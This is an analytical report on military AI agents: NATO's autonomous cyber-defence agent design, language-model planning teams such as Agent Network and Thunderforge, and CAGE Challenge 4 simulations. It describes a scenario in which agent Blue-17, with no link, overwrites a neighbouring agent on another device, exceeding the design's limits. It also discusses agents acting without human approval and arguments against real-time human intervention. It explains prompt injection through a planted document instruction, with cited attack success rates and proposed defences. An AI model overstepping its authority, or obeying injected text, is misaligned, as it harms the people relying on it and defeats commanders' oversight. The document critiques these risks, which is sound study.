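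The execution function carries out the plan with a system administrator's privileges. It checks whether each step worked and what else changed, and adjusts the plan if necessary. The learning function stores the agent's actions and observations along with a score for the outcome. In one example, an agent deletes an unexpected file but then sees the malware's controllers still communicating, and the episode scores −0.09. Kott and colleagues leave open whether agents should keep learning during a mission. They point out that training changes an agent, so testers need new ways to certify it.

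### From a request for help to an agreed plan

An AICA should be able to work alone, but it can collaborate and negotiate with other agents when one of its functions cannot proceed on its own. For example, it may be unable to identify an attack, its plan may need more computing power than it has, or a proposed action may affect a plan it shares with other agents.

The agent first finds out who is available among those it can approach: other authorised agents, the central cyber C2 unit and possibly a human operator. Agents prove their identity with cryptographic keys and tell each other what services and spare capacity they have. The agent then sends only the data that the request requires, because the enemy may have captured one of the recipients. Keys can keep out impostors, but a captured agent may still have valid ones. The security chip that Kott and colleagues recommend would miss a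 later takeover because it checks an agent's software only when the computer starts.

The recipients add what they can from their own knowledge. They can accept a request, reject it or propose an alternative. In one example, agent A discovers that a service is malicious and warns agent B, which runs the same service. B can shut the service down at once or after finishing its current work. It can also agree to shut it down only if A takes over one of B's tasks, or it can ignore the warning.

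Once the replies arrive, the agents negotiate what Theron and colleagues call "a consistent, satisfactory set of conclusions", which might be a shared diagnosis or a division of work. When they agree, the software records the terms and returns an updated plan to the function that requested help, and the agent resumes its work.

Bargaining is dangerous for these agents because malware will try to find and destroy them, and any message can reveal them. Kott and colleagues therefore want agents to hide their messages in ordinary traffic and, if the risk is high, to make themselves undiscoverable to other agents. An undiscoverable agent is safer, but other agents can't ask it for help.

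### Swarms and cohorts

Theron and colleagues distinguish two ways to organise a team: a swarm, in which agents coordinate as equals (horizontal coordination), and a cohort, in which some agents direct others (vertical coordination).

Kott and colleagues describe similar arrangements for a single vehicle. In one, a master agent evaluates all the data and commands client agents, which can be simple scripts or full copies of the master that are ready to replace it. In the other, the agents are peers, and any that lose contact with the rest can keep defending their part of the vehicle. The report doesn't choose between them, and in places it uses "swarm" and "cohort" almost interchangeably. A C2 unit can direct a cohort through the master, but in a swarm it may have to reach several agents and change an agreement they have already made.

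### What the central C2 unit does

The C2 unit has more authority in some roles than in others. An agent without a good plan can ask it for proposed actions and choose freely among them. The agent can also hand the problem over to the unit, which then coordinates a response across many computers. The unit may combine the agents' plans into one and assign each agent a part. It also receives warnings from agents that are themselves under attack.

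The C2 unit is also an authority that agents consult to avoid a wrong decision. This is the closest the design comes to an approval gate, but the agent decides when to ask. A person may not see the question, because Kott and colleagues allow the remote controller to be either a human or an automated system. In one of their scenarios, another AICA at the C2 centre notices a growing number of alerts and queries the vehicle.

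An agent might ask whether to delete a suspicious program. If it receives an authenticated answer, it checks whether it can comply, replies "will do" or explains why it can't, and later reports the result. If no answer comes, it decides for itself. Theron and colleagues also list a fail-safe mode, a move to another computer and, as a last resort, self-destruction. Because the agent can act without approval when the link fails, an enemy who wants it to do so only has to jam the radio.

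An appendix to the 2019 report, by De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott, follows an agent called Blue-17 through 28 seconds without a usable link. The timings are illustrative. Blue-17 detects malware and contacts its C2 unit within a quarter of a second. At 3 seconds it stops waiting for a reply and queries two neighbouring agents, and at 10 seconds it stops waiting for them too. It then diverts the malware into a honeypot, a decoy environment where it can observe the malware. Blue-17 chooses this cautious response because its diagnosis is uncertain.

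Blue-17's next step is less cautious. At 23 seconds it receives a reply with an invalid signature from a neighbour, Blue-23. It concludes that the enemy has compromised Blue-23, quarantines it and overwrites it with a copy of itself. But an invalid signature shows only that the message isn't trustworthy. An enemy could send a badly forged message in Blue-23's name to trick Blue-17 into removing a healthy agent. The main report also allows destructive actions only on the computer where the agent resides, and Blue-23 is on a different device. De Lucia and colleagues suggest requiring several agents to approve before one copies itself elsewhere, but that rule would be hard to follow in their own scenario because nobody is answering.

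### One intrusion, with and without a link

In an invented example, a technician's infected laptop passes malware to an armoured vehicle. Three agents guard the vehicle's driving computer, radio and battle-management system, which shows the crew a map of friendly and enemy positions. Two hours later, while the vehicle is on the road, the malware spreads from the driving computer to the battle-management system and changes a file.

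The battle-management agent detects the change but can't tell where it came from, so it queries the other two. The driving agent reports odd connections since the maintenance, and the radio agent has detected someone scanning its ports. They agree that the driving computer is the source. The battle-management agent could restore the file, but that would blank the crew's map for a minute.

If the link works, the agent asks the C2 unit whether to go ahead. The C2 unit has received similar warnings from two other vehicles that the same laptop serviced, so it takes over the response for all three. It tells the radio agent to refuse any changes to its settings, the driving agent to save a copy of the malware and then isolate its computer, and the battle-management agent to restore the file at the next halt. Each agent confirms that it can do its part and later reports the result.

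If the enemy is jamming the link, the question gets no answer and the agents have no information about the other vehicles. The battle-management agent proposes restoring the file now. The driving agent proposes waiting, because the driver needs the map. The radio agent proposes turning off the radio in case the malware is using it, but that would also prevent the C2 unit from getting through. The battle-management agent runs out of time and restores the file. The map goes blank, and the malware, still active on the driving computer, changes the file again.

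Ten minutes later the link returns and the agent receives an instruction to leave the malware alone so that analysts can study it. The C2 unit sent this instruction before the agent acted, so the agent has to work out whether an order based on old information still applies.

A working communication link can also be unsafe. In one vehicle scenario from Kott and colleagues, malware takes over the communication system and the sensing function detects nothing. Authentication would let the agent reject a forged order, but it wouldn't stop the malware from blocking a real one.

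### What the design leaves open

The design gives agents the terms "accept", "reject" and "propose" for negotiating, but no rule for deciding which proposal should win. Kott and colleagues acknowledge that their report does not specify the negotiation process. An auction could supply the rule, but the agents would then need a common scale to weigh problems such as a minute without a map against a radio that may be compromised.

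The design also has no way to end a deadlock, such as a limit on rounds or a tie-breaking vote. An agent that gets no agreement can still act alone, which keeps it from freezing, but two agents acting alone can undo each other's work. For example, one might restore a system from a backup on a computer that the other has just cut off.

It is also unclear who may overrule whom. Kott and colleagues mention that one agent could have "tactical superiority" over others while a plan is under way, but they do not develop the idea. They require that a remote or local human controller be able to direct an agent when circumstances permit, but do not say whether the vehicle's commander or the C2 unit takes precedence. They list how and why to overrule an agent's goals among the research problems.

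The group planned to leave collaboration and human interaction to the last phase of an eight- to nine-year roadmap, after about five years of work on planning and learning. It makes sense to build one competent agent before a team, but the C2 unit's authority affects the design of even a single agent, because the agent's programmers have to decide when it must ask the unit and how long it must wait for an answer.

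### Prototypes and later versions

Theron and colleagues hoped to have a basic prototype by 2019. An international working group that continued the project built one, AICAproto21, in 2021. *Case Study A* (Blakely, Horsthemke and colleagues, 2023) reports that the prototype could take a defensive action when an attack was indicated. Its builders focused on the framework, tried only a narrow range of scenarios and left automated reasoning for later. The prototype ran as several containers, which are self-contained software packages, and the builders worried that this would overburden small machines such as drones. The work showed that the parts could operate together, but it did not test whether an agent could choose well among several responses.

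A prototype faced human opponents at NATO's Cyber Coalition exercise in Estonia in 2022. Six teams had to defend their networks and watch over a simulated local power grid while hindering the other teams. Three randomly chosen teams received the agent. *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* (Blakely, Billings and colleagues, 2023) reports that the organisers measured how long systems stayed up and asked the teams for their own assessments. The trial showed that the agent's automated responses and its interaction with operators needed more work.

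Random assignment makes this a fairer test than most demonstrations, but only six teams took part. Even if the agent had no effect, the three teams that had it would take the top three places by chance one time in 20. The prototype also did a different job from the agent in the 2018 design. Argonne National Laboratory, which developed the prototype, says it mapped the relationships between attacks and target systems and advised users on what to do next. It mainly supported human decisions, so the exercise provides little evidence about how an agent would perform when cut off from its operators.

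The 2023 book *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber Defense Agent (AICA)*, which Kott edited, develops the architecture further. Theron's chapter presents a successor called MASCARA, in which each function of an agent becomes a "MicroAgent", so that a single AICA is itself a multi-agent system. In another chapter, Chatterjee and colleagues compare possible negotiation techniques and demonstrate one in a simulated navigation and communication task, where agents learned joint strategies by trial and error. Their comparison gives designers several candidates for the missing bargaining rule but doesn't give NATO countries a common one.

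Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, calls for a clear protocol for handing responsibility from the agent to the remote centre and back. He also argues against letting people intervene in real time. He compares this to a passenger taking over a self-driving car when a pedestrian steps into the road. A passenger who rarely drives any more will probably do worse than the car, and Kott thinks a person would do even worse in cyber defence, where events are faster and there is more data. He wants supervisors to watch the agent and deliberately change its goals and limits while it runs.

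This argument is persuasive for decisions that take a fraction of a second but weaker for slower ones, such as whether to wipe a computer in a parked vehicle, where a person has time to think and may know things the agent doesn't. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2018 design, in which an agent consults a human to avoid mistakes. The book leaves the matter partly open, because in Kott's own preview of its chapter on human interaction, operators approve or modify an agent's actions when conditions permit. In that chapter, Holder and colleagues expect the main users to be frontline operators with little or no knowledge of cybersecurity or AI. Their approval would mean little unless the agent could explain its options in terms of the mission, for example by warning that the map will go blank for a minute.

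*REGARD*, by Blakely, Mittal and colleagues, presents a project at Argonne and Mississippi State University on rules of engagement for automated cyber-defence agents. Such rules could limit what an agent does when nobody can reach it.

### Criticism in 2025 and 2026

Landolt, Würsch and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity*, favour the AICA idea and examine how to make its agents coordinate. They propose training the agents together by trial and error, with rewards for good joint results. For a single agent in charge of a whole network, the number of possible situations grows exponentially, whereas a team can split the network up. The survey identifies scale and resistance to deliberate deception as unsolved problems. Both matter more to an army than to most users. Training is also difficult because all the agents change their behaviour as they learn,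 which makes it hard to tell which action caused a good result.

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) argue in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that existing AICAs mostly rely on correlations, which an attacker can exploit by making harmless activity look suspicious. They also find the agents' decisions hard to audit. They add that nothing forces an agent to investigate in a fixed order before it acts, so it could respond to an ambiguous signal by shutting down its own network.

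The first complaint applies more to particular implementations than to the architecture, which leaves designers free to choose how an agent predicts the effects of its actions. Kott partly anticipated the second in 2023, when he asked designers to let agents communicate how they reach decisions and what information they use. But explaining a bad action afterwards doesn't prevent it. The third complaint is the most serious, because the NATO design lets an agent in combat act on one of the first plans it finds.

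Zhang and colleagues propose an alternative that learns causes and effects from past network data and turns them into a map of permitted steps. The agent can't take a disruptive action until it has completed the required stages of investigation. One decision-making program looks for threats, and a second, more conservative one challenges it. When the two programs disagree or the evidence is weak, the system can refer the case to a person.

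On a public dataset of attacks on internet-connected devices, this system wrongly flagged 1.8 per cent of harmless activity, compared with 8.4 per cent for the best of three earlier methods. It missed about 4 per cent of attacks. The test used recorded data, so no attacker could adapt to the defence, and it was a better measure of detection than of how a response would affect a working vehicle.

Zhang and colleagues also warn that agents in a team can persuade each other of the same wrong account of an attack. The NATO design is vulnerable to this because its agents negotiate a single conclusion, and agreement among three agents means little if all three have seen the same planted evidence. Referring doubtful cases to a person would help, but only if the agent can reach one. Somebody still has to decide in advance what the agent may do when it can't, such as on a vehicle with a jammed radio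 and no specialist on board.

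## Language-model agents for planning and targeting support

Agents at a headquarters work under easier conditions than agents in a vehicle whose signals are being jammed. They have more electricity and computing power, their commanders are often in the same building, and their work can take hours or weeks. Since 2025 the Pentagon, Airbus and others have announced teams of headquarters agents built on large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. Their developers present them mostly as decision support, but agents that search the data and draft the options also influence the decision.

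Most public information about these teams comes from the organisations that design, buy or sell them. Their announcements and diagrams can't show whether the options the agents propose are good, or how carefully a tired officer would read them.

### How a language-model agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it can't look up fuel stocks or move a unit on a map. To turn it into an agent, engineers add memory and tools such as database searches and simulators. They also write a program that runs the model in a loop until it reaches its goal or a person has to step in.

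Suppose a logistics officer asks on Monday whether a brigade has enough diesel to last until Friday. The model produces a request to search the fuel database. The surrounding program runs the search and adds the result, 90,000 litres, to the model's input. The model then produces a second request, for the brigade's consumption, which is 20,000 litres a day. Four days take 80,000 litres, so the agent answers that the brigade will have 10,000 left. If the second search had failed, the model could have tried another source, such as last week's supply reports.

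An agent's memory holds the goal, the results so far and sometimes notes from earlier tasks. Many agents also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a chosen library, such as doctrine manuals, and gives the model the relevant passages before it answers. People can check the answer against those passages, but anyone who adds a false document to the library can influence the answers.

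The model only requests actions, and the surrounding program carries them out. That makes the program the right place to enforce limits. If the program has no permission to change the fuel database, the agent can't change it, whatever text the model produces.

Long tasks are risky because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If an agent gets each step right 98 per cent of the time and its errors go uncorrected, it will complete 20 steps without a mistake about 67 per cent of the time and 50 steps about 36 per cent of the time. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, and newer models can handle longer tasks, but a plan for a division involves far more than 50 steps.

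### A design for the Brazilian armed forces

A single agent with access to everything would be hard to check and a valuable target for an enemy, so designers usually have an orchestrator agent divide each request among specialist agents. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* describes such a team for Brazil's navy, army and air force. Braga and colleagues at the country's Aeronautics Institute of Technology published the paper in September 2026.

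Their orchestrator, which they call the orchestration core, takes requests from commanders, analysts and staff officers. Each specialist agent can use only the tools and data that its role requires. Braga and colleagues see four uses for the team:

- Decision support, such as estimating how serious a threat is, comparing supply routes or ranking tasks by criteria the command has set.
- Situational analysis, such as comparing the two sides' forces and finding gaps in radar coverage.
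- Feasibility studies, mainly for purchases and long-term planning.
- Countermeasure suggestions, such as moving a unit, changing a ship's depth or speed, or isolating part of a computer network.

The last of these comes closest to combat, and the design excludes any autonomous execution of attacks.

Braga and colleagues suggest running the team of agents on open language models such as Llama or Mistral, which Brazil could host on its own servers instead of sending military data to a foreign company.

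### Following one request

Braga and colleagues illustrate the design with a joint air-defence operation. In an invented example of the same kind, an unidentified aircraft is flying low towards a dam, and the commander asks for options. The orchestrator gives the work to four specialists:

| Agent | What it consults | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Air force radar, navy radio intercepts, flight plans | A small aircraft with no flight plan, probably a smuggler |
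| Logistics | Readiness records | A fighter can reach it in 10 minutes, and an army missile battery covers the dam |
| Law | Rules of engagement | The fighter may intercept and warn, but firing needs approval from higher up |
| Simulation | The other agents' results | The aircraft will reach the dam in 14 minutes, which leaves 4 minutes to identify it |

The first three agents can work at the same time, but the simulation agent has to wait for the aircraft's speed and the fighter's position. The orchestrator then merges the answers into three courses of action: send the fighter, put the battery on alert and keep watching, or do both. Each option comes with its timing, legal conditions and links to the supporting evidence.

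The system then stops at its approval gate. The commander chooses to do both, and the orders go out only after that choice. If the agents later recommend firing, that recommendation must also pass the gate.

The links to the evidence let the commander check a recommendation before accepting it. Suppose the pilot filed a flight plan an hour ago, but the agents' copy of the database is six hours old. The intelligence agent's statement that there is no flight plan would be wrong, but it and every conclusion that depends on it would still have a source. A staff officer who opened the link would see when the copy was last updated and might question the whole assessment, but with 14 minutes to go, the officer may never open it.

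Merging the answers can also hide disagreements between agents. The simulation agent might rank firing at once as the best way to protect the dam, while the legal agent classifies it as unlawful. Dropping the option would keep the commander from making an unlawful choice, but if the legal agent has misapplied the rules, the commander never learns that a lawful option existed. Braga and colleagues don't specify how the orchestrator should settle these conflicts. A cautious designer would show the commander the option with the legal objection beside it.

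### Permissions, attacks and a proposed test

An agent's freedom depends on where it works. In administrative work, it can combine non-sensitive records and write reports largely by itself. On strategic questions, it can draw on consolidated intelligence, but only to produce analyses, and generals and the defence ministry make the decisions. In a theatre of operations, it can propose courses of action for the commander's approval. At the tactical level, it may receive live data from a ship or aircraft but can only issue alerts and suggestions, and people directly control anything that affects a weapon.

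This order is sensible because it gives agents the least freedom in the most dangerous work. But the gate covers only recommendations that could affect operational or weapon systems, so an agent could wrongly rank a village as a low priority for protection without triggering it. A person would still see the ranking but would not have to approve it.

An enemy can also try to steer the agents through prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in material that an agent will read. For example, a captured document might contain an instruction to treat a certain road as clear of mines. A language model receives both orders and evidence as text and can't reliably distinguish them. Braga and colleagues cite research in which attacks on teams of communicating agents succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time when the teams lacked adequate safeguards. They propose keeping outside material separate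 from authenticated orders, tracing every command to a known person and watching for agents that drift from their assigned task.

Their system is still a concept without a prototype, but they propose a way to test one in a simulated joint exercise. Evaluators would measure how much sooner the commander gets options, how well the options match those of experts, and how many recommendations come with a complete chain of evidence. They would also attack the system and record how often the attacks work. Finally, they would measure the burden of human oversight, including how long approval takes and how often people overrule the agents.

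The share of recommendations that commanders reject will be hard to interpret. If it is 1 per cent, the agents may be excellent or the commanders may have stopped reading the recommendations. Evaluators could tell the difference by planting some bad recommendations and counting how many the commanders accept.

### Agent Network

The Pentagon has taken Agent Network beyond the concept stage but has published much less about how it works. It is one of the seven "pace-setting projects" in the department's January 2026 AI strategy. The Department of War says the builders are Palantir, the company behind the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, and Lumbra, a newer firm that supplies orchestration software. Pacific, Southern and European Commands are partners.

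MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* dates the launch to June 25, 2026 and reports that work will start with military decision-making and "predictive targeting". The latter term could mean forecasting where a missile launcher will move next, or proposing targets before an analyst has looked for any. The longer-term aim is a common network of agents, so that units don't each have to build their own.

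The Department of War promises that commanders will remain in charge of every decision and that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". MeriTalk reports that people will have supervisory roles. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the project, describes the project's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". These statements can all be true if agents prepare and pass on each step while a person authorises the strike, but the department hasn't explained which steps need human approval.

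The launch announcement is good evidence of who is paying for the system, who is building it and what officials have publicly promised. It doesn't give the number of agents, an error rate or a comparison with an ordinary staff. The department says testing will continue throughout development and fielding, so the launch doesn't mean testing is complete.

### Thunderforge

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, chose Scale AI to lead Thunderforge, a prototype for war planning. According to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025), Scale and Microsoft supply the language models and Anduril supplies its Lattice data-sharing system. Thunderforge is meant to help its first users, planners at Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, draft plans and run AI wargames that compare courses of action. Scale promised that the tools would be "always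 under human oversight".

In one role, several agents criticise a draft plan from the standpoint of different military domains. IEEE Spectrum's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* says they look for weaknesses that human planners have missed. This is a good first use for an unproven system because a mistaken criticism wastes some staff time, whereas if agents wrote the draft, their false assumptions could reach the commander.

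The more ambitious role for agents is running simulations. The US military has hundreds of computer models of combat and supply, but most need a specialist to operate them and can take days to run. Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) explains that staffs often drop this kind of modelling first in a crisis. Thunderforge would let a planner type a question, such as whether a brigade could still land on time with its main port closed. Agents would set up the simulation, collect the results and start further runs with different assumptions. One of the first models connected is SAFE-SiM, a DARPA simulator that spans the seabed to space.

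This could give useful analysis to planners who now go without it, but it could also remove the specialist who knows what a model leaves out. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, the short version of Scale's case, Tadross and Jonker (2026) promise thousands of simulations overnight, and in their foreword to the longer paper they write of millions. More runs help to explore chance events but don't correct a mistake that every run shares. If the simulator assumes that the enemy has half as many missiles as it really has, a million runs will still lead to the wrong plan.

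Bryce Goodman, who leads the programme at the Defense Innovation Unit, acknowledges that a language model can also produce a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia. Running the plan in a simulator with a map would expose that error, but it would not show whether the plan pursued the right objective.

Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported that Indo-Pacific Command planned to use the Thunderforge tools in its Pacific Sentry tabletop exercise. The command tried some of them in June 2025. In January 2026, Scale AI wrote that testing was under way at both commands. The company also promotes "living plans" that update themselves from live sensor data, but acknowledges that it does not yet have this capability.

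#### The 36 per cent figure

Scale AI now advertises faster planning in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page on the Defense One site that offers an eBook about Thunderforge. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, attributes the figure to independent tests by "a leading defense research organization", in which planning teams finished mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups, with work of equal or better quality.

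A comparison with a control group is better evidence than a demonstration. But the summary doesn't name the organisation, and outsiders can't tell how reliable the result is without knowing how many teams took part and how judges scored their work. The advertisement also overstates the result, because mission analysis, in which a staff works out what its orders require, is only one of seven steps in US joint planning. If it took a quarter of the total time, doing it 36 per cent faster would shorten planning by 9 per cent, unless the agents sped up other steps too.

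### Airbus and designs outside the United States

The European company Airbus is developing a framework that picks the combination of agents a task needs. As of June 2026, it had defined about 90 specialist agents. One selects relevant images, sensor data and text, and another can direct drones or satellites to collect more. Users would type a request in ordinary language and see the results on a map. Airbus eventually wants an "AI agent mesh" that connects soldiers' handheld devices with the computers at regional headquarters. It has already worked with armed forces to develop and test language models for military decision-making.

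The system's stated purpose is to advise commanders, and it is intended to give traceable answers with fewer invented facts. But one of its agents also directs drones. Moving a drone takes it away from another task and may reveal what a headquarters is interested in. Airbus doesn't explain whether a person must approve such a move.

The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes the Centre's first AI-enabled wargame, held in Norway that November to test whether people and language models could work together across all parts of the game.

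Chinese military writers describe a "command brain" that would plan battles with AI. Scale AI reported in January 2026 that development of the command brain was well under way, and that Chinese models such as DeepSeek's supported experiments in battle planning, logistics and intelligence analysis. Scale has a commercial interest in presenting this as a race, but it concedes that many Chinese systems are immature and hard to integrate. It also describes Chinese work on "counter-AI warfare", which uses decoys and disguised signatures to mislead an enemy's software. A planning agent that accepted sensor data without checking it would report such a decoy to the commander as a target.

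### Rebuilding the headquarters

Some proponents want to reorganise the staff itself. Western staffs still have separate sections for functions such as personnel, intelligence, operations and logistics, an arrangement dating from Napoleon's time. In *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) propose three smaller alternatives.

The Networked Staff keeps the sections but gives each a few people and an agent. A small intelligence team and its agent work out what the enemy might do. Their assessment goes directly to the agent for artillery and air strikes, which compares possible targets with the available ammunition. Human experts review the agents' conclusions before the commander receives them. The review provides a check but slows the flow of data, and the system works less well if the links between agents break.

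In the Relational Staff, groups of agents run entire planning cycles in seconds and compete with each other. One group might plan a defence that channels the enemy into artillery fire, while another plans to strike first. The commander, perhaps with a small command team, chooses between the plans. Jensen and Strohmeyer acknowledge that this approach depends on the commander having enough experience to ask the right questions. The plans may also be less independent than they appear, since two groups built on the same language model could overlook the same danger.

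The Adaptive Staff is organized around the planning process instead of the traditional staff sections. A small human team uses a planning agent to develop options. Other agents check these options against current supplies and enemy movements and send back corrections, so the plan keeps changing with the situation. People guide the process and make the decisions.

Jensen and Strohmeyer held workshops with experienced officers and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to rate the three staff designs against a Chinese blockade, missile campaign and landing. All three preferred the Adaptive Staff. However, they were rating written descriptions, and language models may favour one that sounds flexible. Their ratings are weak support for the study's finding that smaller staffs consistently produced more good options faster, because the study did not test working headquarters against each other. Jensen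 and Strohmeyer recommend years of wargames between rival staff designs.

CSIS discloses in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* that the CDAO funded the study and that Strohmeyer works for Scale AI. Three months earlier, Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer (2025) had argued for such systems in *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?* Tadross runs Scale's public-sector business. In May 2026 the Pentagon gave the company a $500 million contract, five times the size of its previous one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). The office that buys the agents and the company that sells them both contributed to the argument for reorganising around them, though this does not make the proposals wrong.

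In an article hosted by American University (2025), Jensen describes experiments he ran at Marine Corps University in which even basic language models sped up staff work and contributed ideas. By contrast, an article in Military Strategy Magazine cites recent experiments at the US Army War College and questions whether language models are ready for campaign-level planning. Its doubts are strongest about the parts of planning that depend on judgement, which it calls military art as opposed to science.

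Even so, some units have begun to plan teams of agents. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that a US Army cyber task force had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team, including its network analysts. Such a map shows which jobs the task force thinks agents could do, but it would still have to show that agents can do them.

### Two meanings of "on the loop"

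Scale AI argues that commanders should move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". In planning, they would choose among finished courses of action instead of approving every small step. This is a modest change, because they would still be in the loop for that choice.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Scale applies the phrase to systems that act while a person watches. Its example is missile defence, where Aegis and Patriot can engage incoming weapons faster than a chain of command could respond. Speed is a strong argument for this arrangement in missile defence, but not in planning. Scale says a plan for a whole theatre can take two years. If agents cut that to two days, a three-hour staff review would add about 6 per cent to the time.

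Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare*, a memo on doctrine, proposes that agents should be able to advise, recommend or orchestrate depending on the task and the consequences. Armed forces could rely on them sooner for logistics, while lethal or escalatory actions would require more human judgement and legal assurance. The longer paper would keep direct human decisions for individual targets and for fighting in cities, even if that takes longer. These distinctions are more useful than a general call to move people onto the loop, because a commander could turn them into a list of who approves what.

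The value of such approvals depends partly on how agents explain their outputs. Scale AI lists chain-of-thought reasoning, the written steps a model produces on the way to an answer, among the features that make its alerting system a "trusted partner". Later in the same paper, the company warns that a convincing rationale can hide manipulation or error, and that militaries should rely on testing and independent checks instead. That warning is right, and it applies equally to the Brazilian design if an agent's justification is only a well-written story instead of links to data that someone can open.

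### Where authority sits

The designs place the main human decision at different points:

| Design | Who organises the agents' work | What people decide | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braga and colleagues | Orchestration core | Whether to approve anything affecting operational or weapon systems | Concept, September 2026 |
| Agent Network | Orchestration software, details not public | "Every decision", according to the Department of War | Launched June 2026, with testing to continue |
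| Thunderforge | Planners and coordinating agents | Which options to develop and present | Prototype in testing, January 2026 |
| Airbus | The framework | What task to set and how to use the results | In development, June 2026 |
| Networked Staff | Staff sections and their agents | Whether each section's conclusions are sound | Concept, July 2025 |
| Relational Staff | Competing groups of agents | Which group's plan to follow | Concept, July 2025 |
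| Adaptive Staff | Human team, through a planning agent | How to steer the plan and when to act | Concept, July 2025 |

The commander makes the final decision in nearly every row of the table, but the number of people who can object beforehand varies a great deal. Cutting the staff saves time partly by removing people whose job was to raise objections. In a Networked Staff, an intelligence officer could notice that the flight plans were out of date and correct the mistake before it reached the commander. In a Relational Staff, the commander might receive two competing plans based on the same outdated database, with no specialist to check them first.

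Jensen and Strohmeyer's Networked Staff has agents for intelligence, manoeuvre, strikes, command and control, protection, logistics and information, but none for law. A human legal adviser could still review the finished options. But if the agents produce a new set every few minutes, the adviser will either slow the headquarters down or approve plans without reading them properly.

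## What simulations show

In much of the simulation research on military agents, they defend an imaginary computer network, or language models make decisions in an invented crisis.

### CAGE Challenge 4

CAGE Challenge 4 is a public contest in which a team of software agents defends a simulated network. The TTCP CAGE working group, part of a defence research partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, set it up to encourage research. The group said more research was needed before such agents could be used in operations.

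The network has a headquarters with three zones and two deployed networks with two zones each. Four agents guard one deployed zone each, and a fifth guards the whole headquarters. The attacker starts in a separate, undefended contractor network. According to the organisers' instructions, *cage challenge 4*, the defenders can clear the attacker out of their own zones but never out of the contractor network.

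Each defender sees only its own part of the network and can broadcast eight bits to the others at every step. An episode lasts 500 steps and has three phases. During an active mission, the operational zone involved is cut off from other zones, so the defenders have to adapt to changing rules about which connections to allow.

The attacker is a scripted program that chooses its moves from a table of probabilities. For example, once it has full control of a machine and has scanned the surrounding zone, it is equally likely to disrupt the machine's operations or degrade its services. Simulated users on the network set off false alarms and occasionally fall for a phishing message, which gives the attacker a new way in.

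A defender can analyse a machine, remove malicious processes, set up a decoy, block traffic or restore the machine to a clean state. In *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025), blocking traffic takes one step, analysis two, removal three and restoration five.

The team loses points when users can't work or reach a service, and when the attacker disrupts something. A perfect score is zero, and a team that does nothing scores about −6,593. All five agents receive the same score, which encourages them to protect the whole network but doesn't show which agent made a mistake. Dudman and Bull therefore trained their agents on a separate score for each zone.

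### Language models and trained agents on one team

Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, put language-model agents into this network alongside agents that had learned by trial and error. The latter used KEEP, a contest entry whose developers had released their code.

The organisers had left the meaning of the eight-bit message open, so Castro and colleagues defined one:

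| Bits | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | One bit for each agent's network, set to 1 if the sender has detected malicious activity coming from there |
| 5 and 6 | The worst compromise in the sender's own network: 00 for none, 01 for a scan or remote exploit, 10 for user-level access, 11 for administrator-level access |
| 7 | Set to 1 if the sender is still busy with an action |

The message 00001101, for example, means that malicious activity is coming from agent 4's network, an intruder has user-level access in the sender's network, and the sender is busy. A message this short can raise an alarm, but it can't carry the offers and counter-offers in NATO's AICA design.

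A team of only trained agents averaged −493 against a range of attackers. A team running only on GPT-4o-mini averaged −2,547.2, and it did worse than no defence at all against an attacker that concentrated on disrupting services. Excluding training time, the trained team's runs took 45.2 seconds on average. The language-model team's took 4,704.6 seconds, about 104 times as long.

In the mixed team, one language-model agent guarded the headquarters and four trained agents guarded the deployed zones. Castro and colleagues tried several models in the headquarters role, and o3-mini scored best but was the slowest. It used its teammates' messages sensibly, for instance by removing suspicious processes after another agent reported an intrusion. It also misread some messages, and in one case attributed agent 3's message to agent 4.

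The language models were at a disadvantage because their prompt didn't mention the scoring. Castro and colleagues left it out to see how the models would reason about a real network. The prompt did include a warning that restoring a machine disrupts its users, which may be why the model avoided doing so.

Each condition also had only two episodes, which is enough to make a 2,000-point gap between the teams credible but not to rank models with close scores. The models are out of date. The difference in speed may last longer than the difference in skill, because a language model has to write out its answer while a small trained network makes one quick calculation.

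### An audit of the scores

Rice, Park and Kwasinski wanted to measure how much a human supervisor adds to a trained team, but first had to examine the CAGE 4 contest to find out what its scores meant (*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, November 2026).

Researchers use two trained teams, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, for comparison. In a rerun, KEEP scored −191.34, against a published −193.68, and H-MARL Expert scored −131.34, against a published −129.53. The published scores are therefore reproducible.

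The scores depend heavily on the attacker, however. Rice and colleagues wrote a harsher one that has the same moves as the standard attacker but chooses them with different probabilities. It gains control of machines faster, returns more often to those it already controls, and spends more of its time on disruption. On the same 100 episodes, KEEP's score fell from −187.32 to −1,115.65 and H-MARL Expert's from −136.43 to −842.76, so both lost about six times as many points. Rice and colleagues set the probabilities by hand, without searching for the most damaging ones, so a real attacker who studied the defenders could do more damage.

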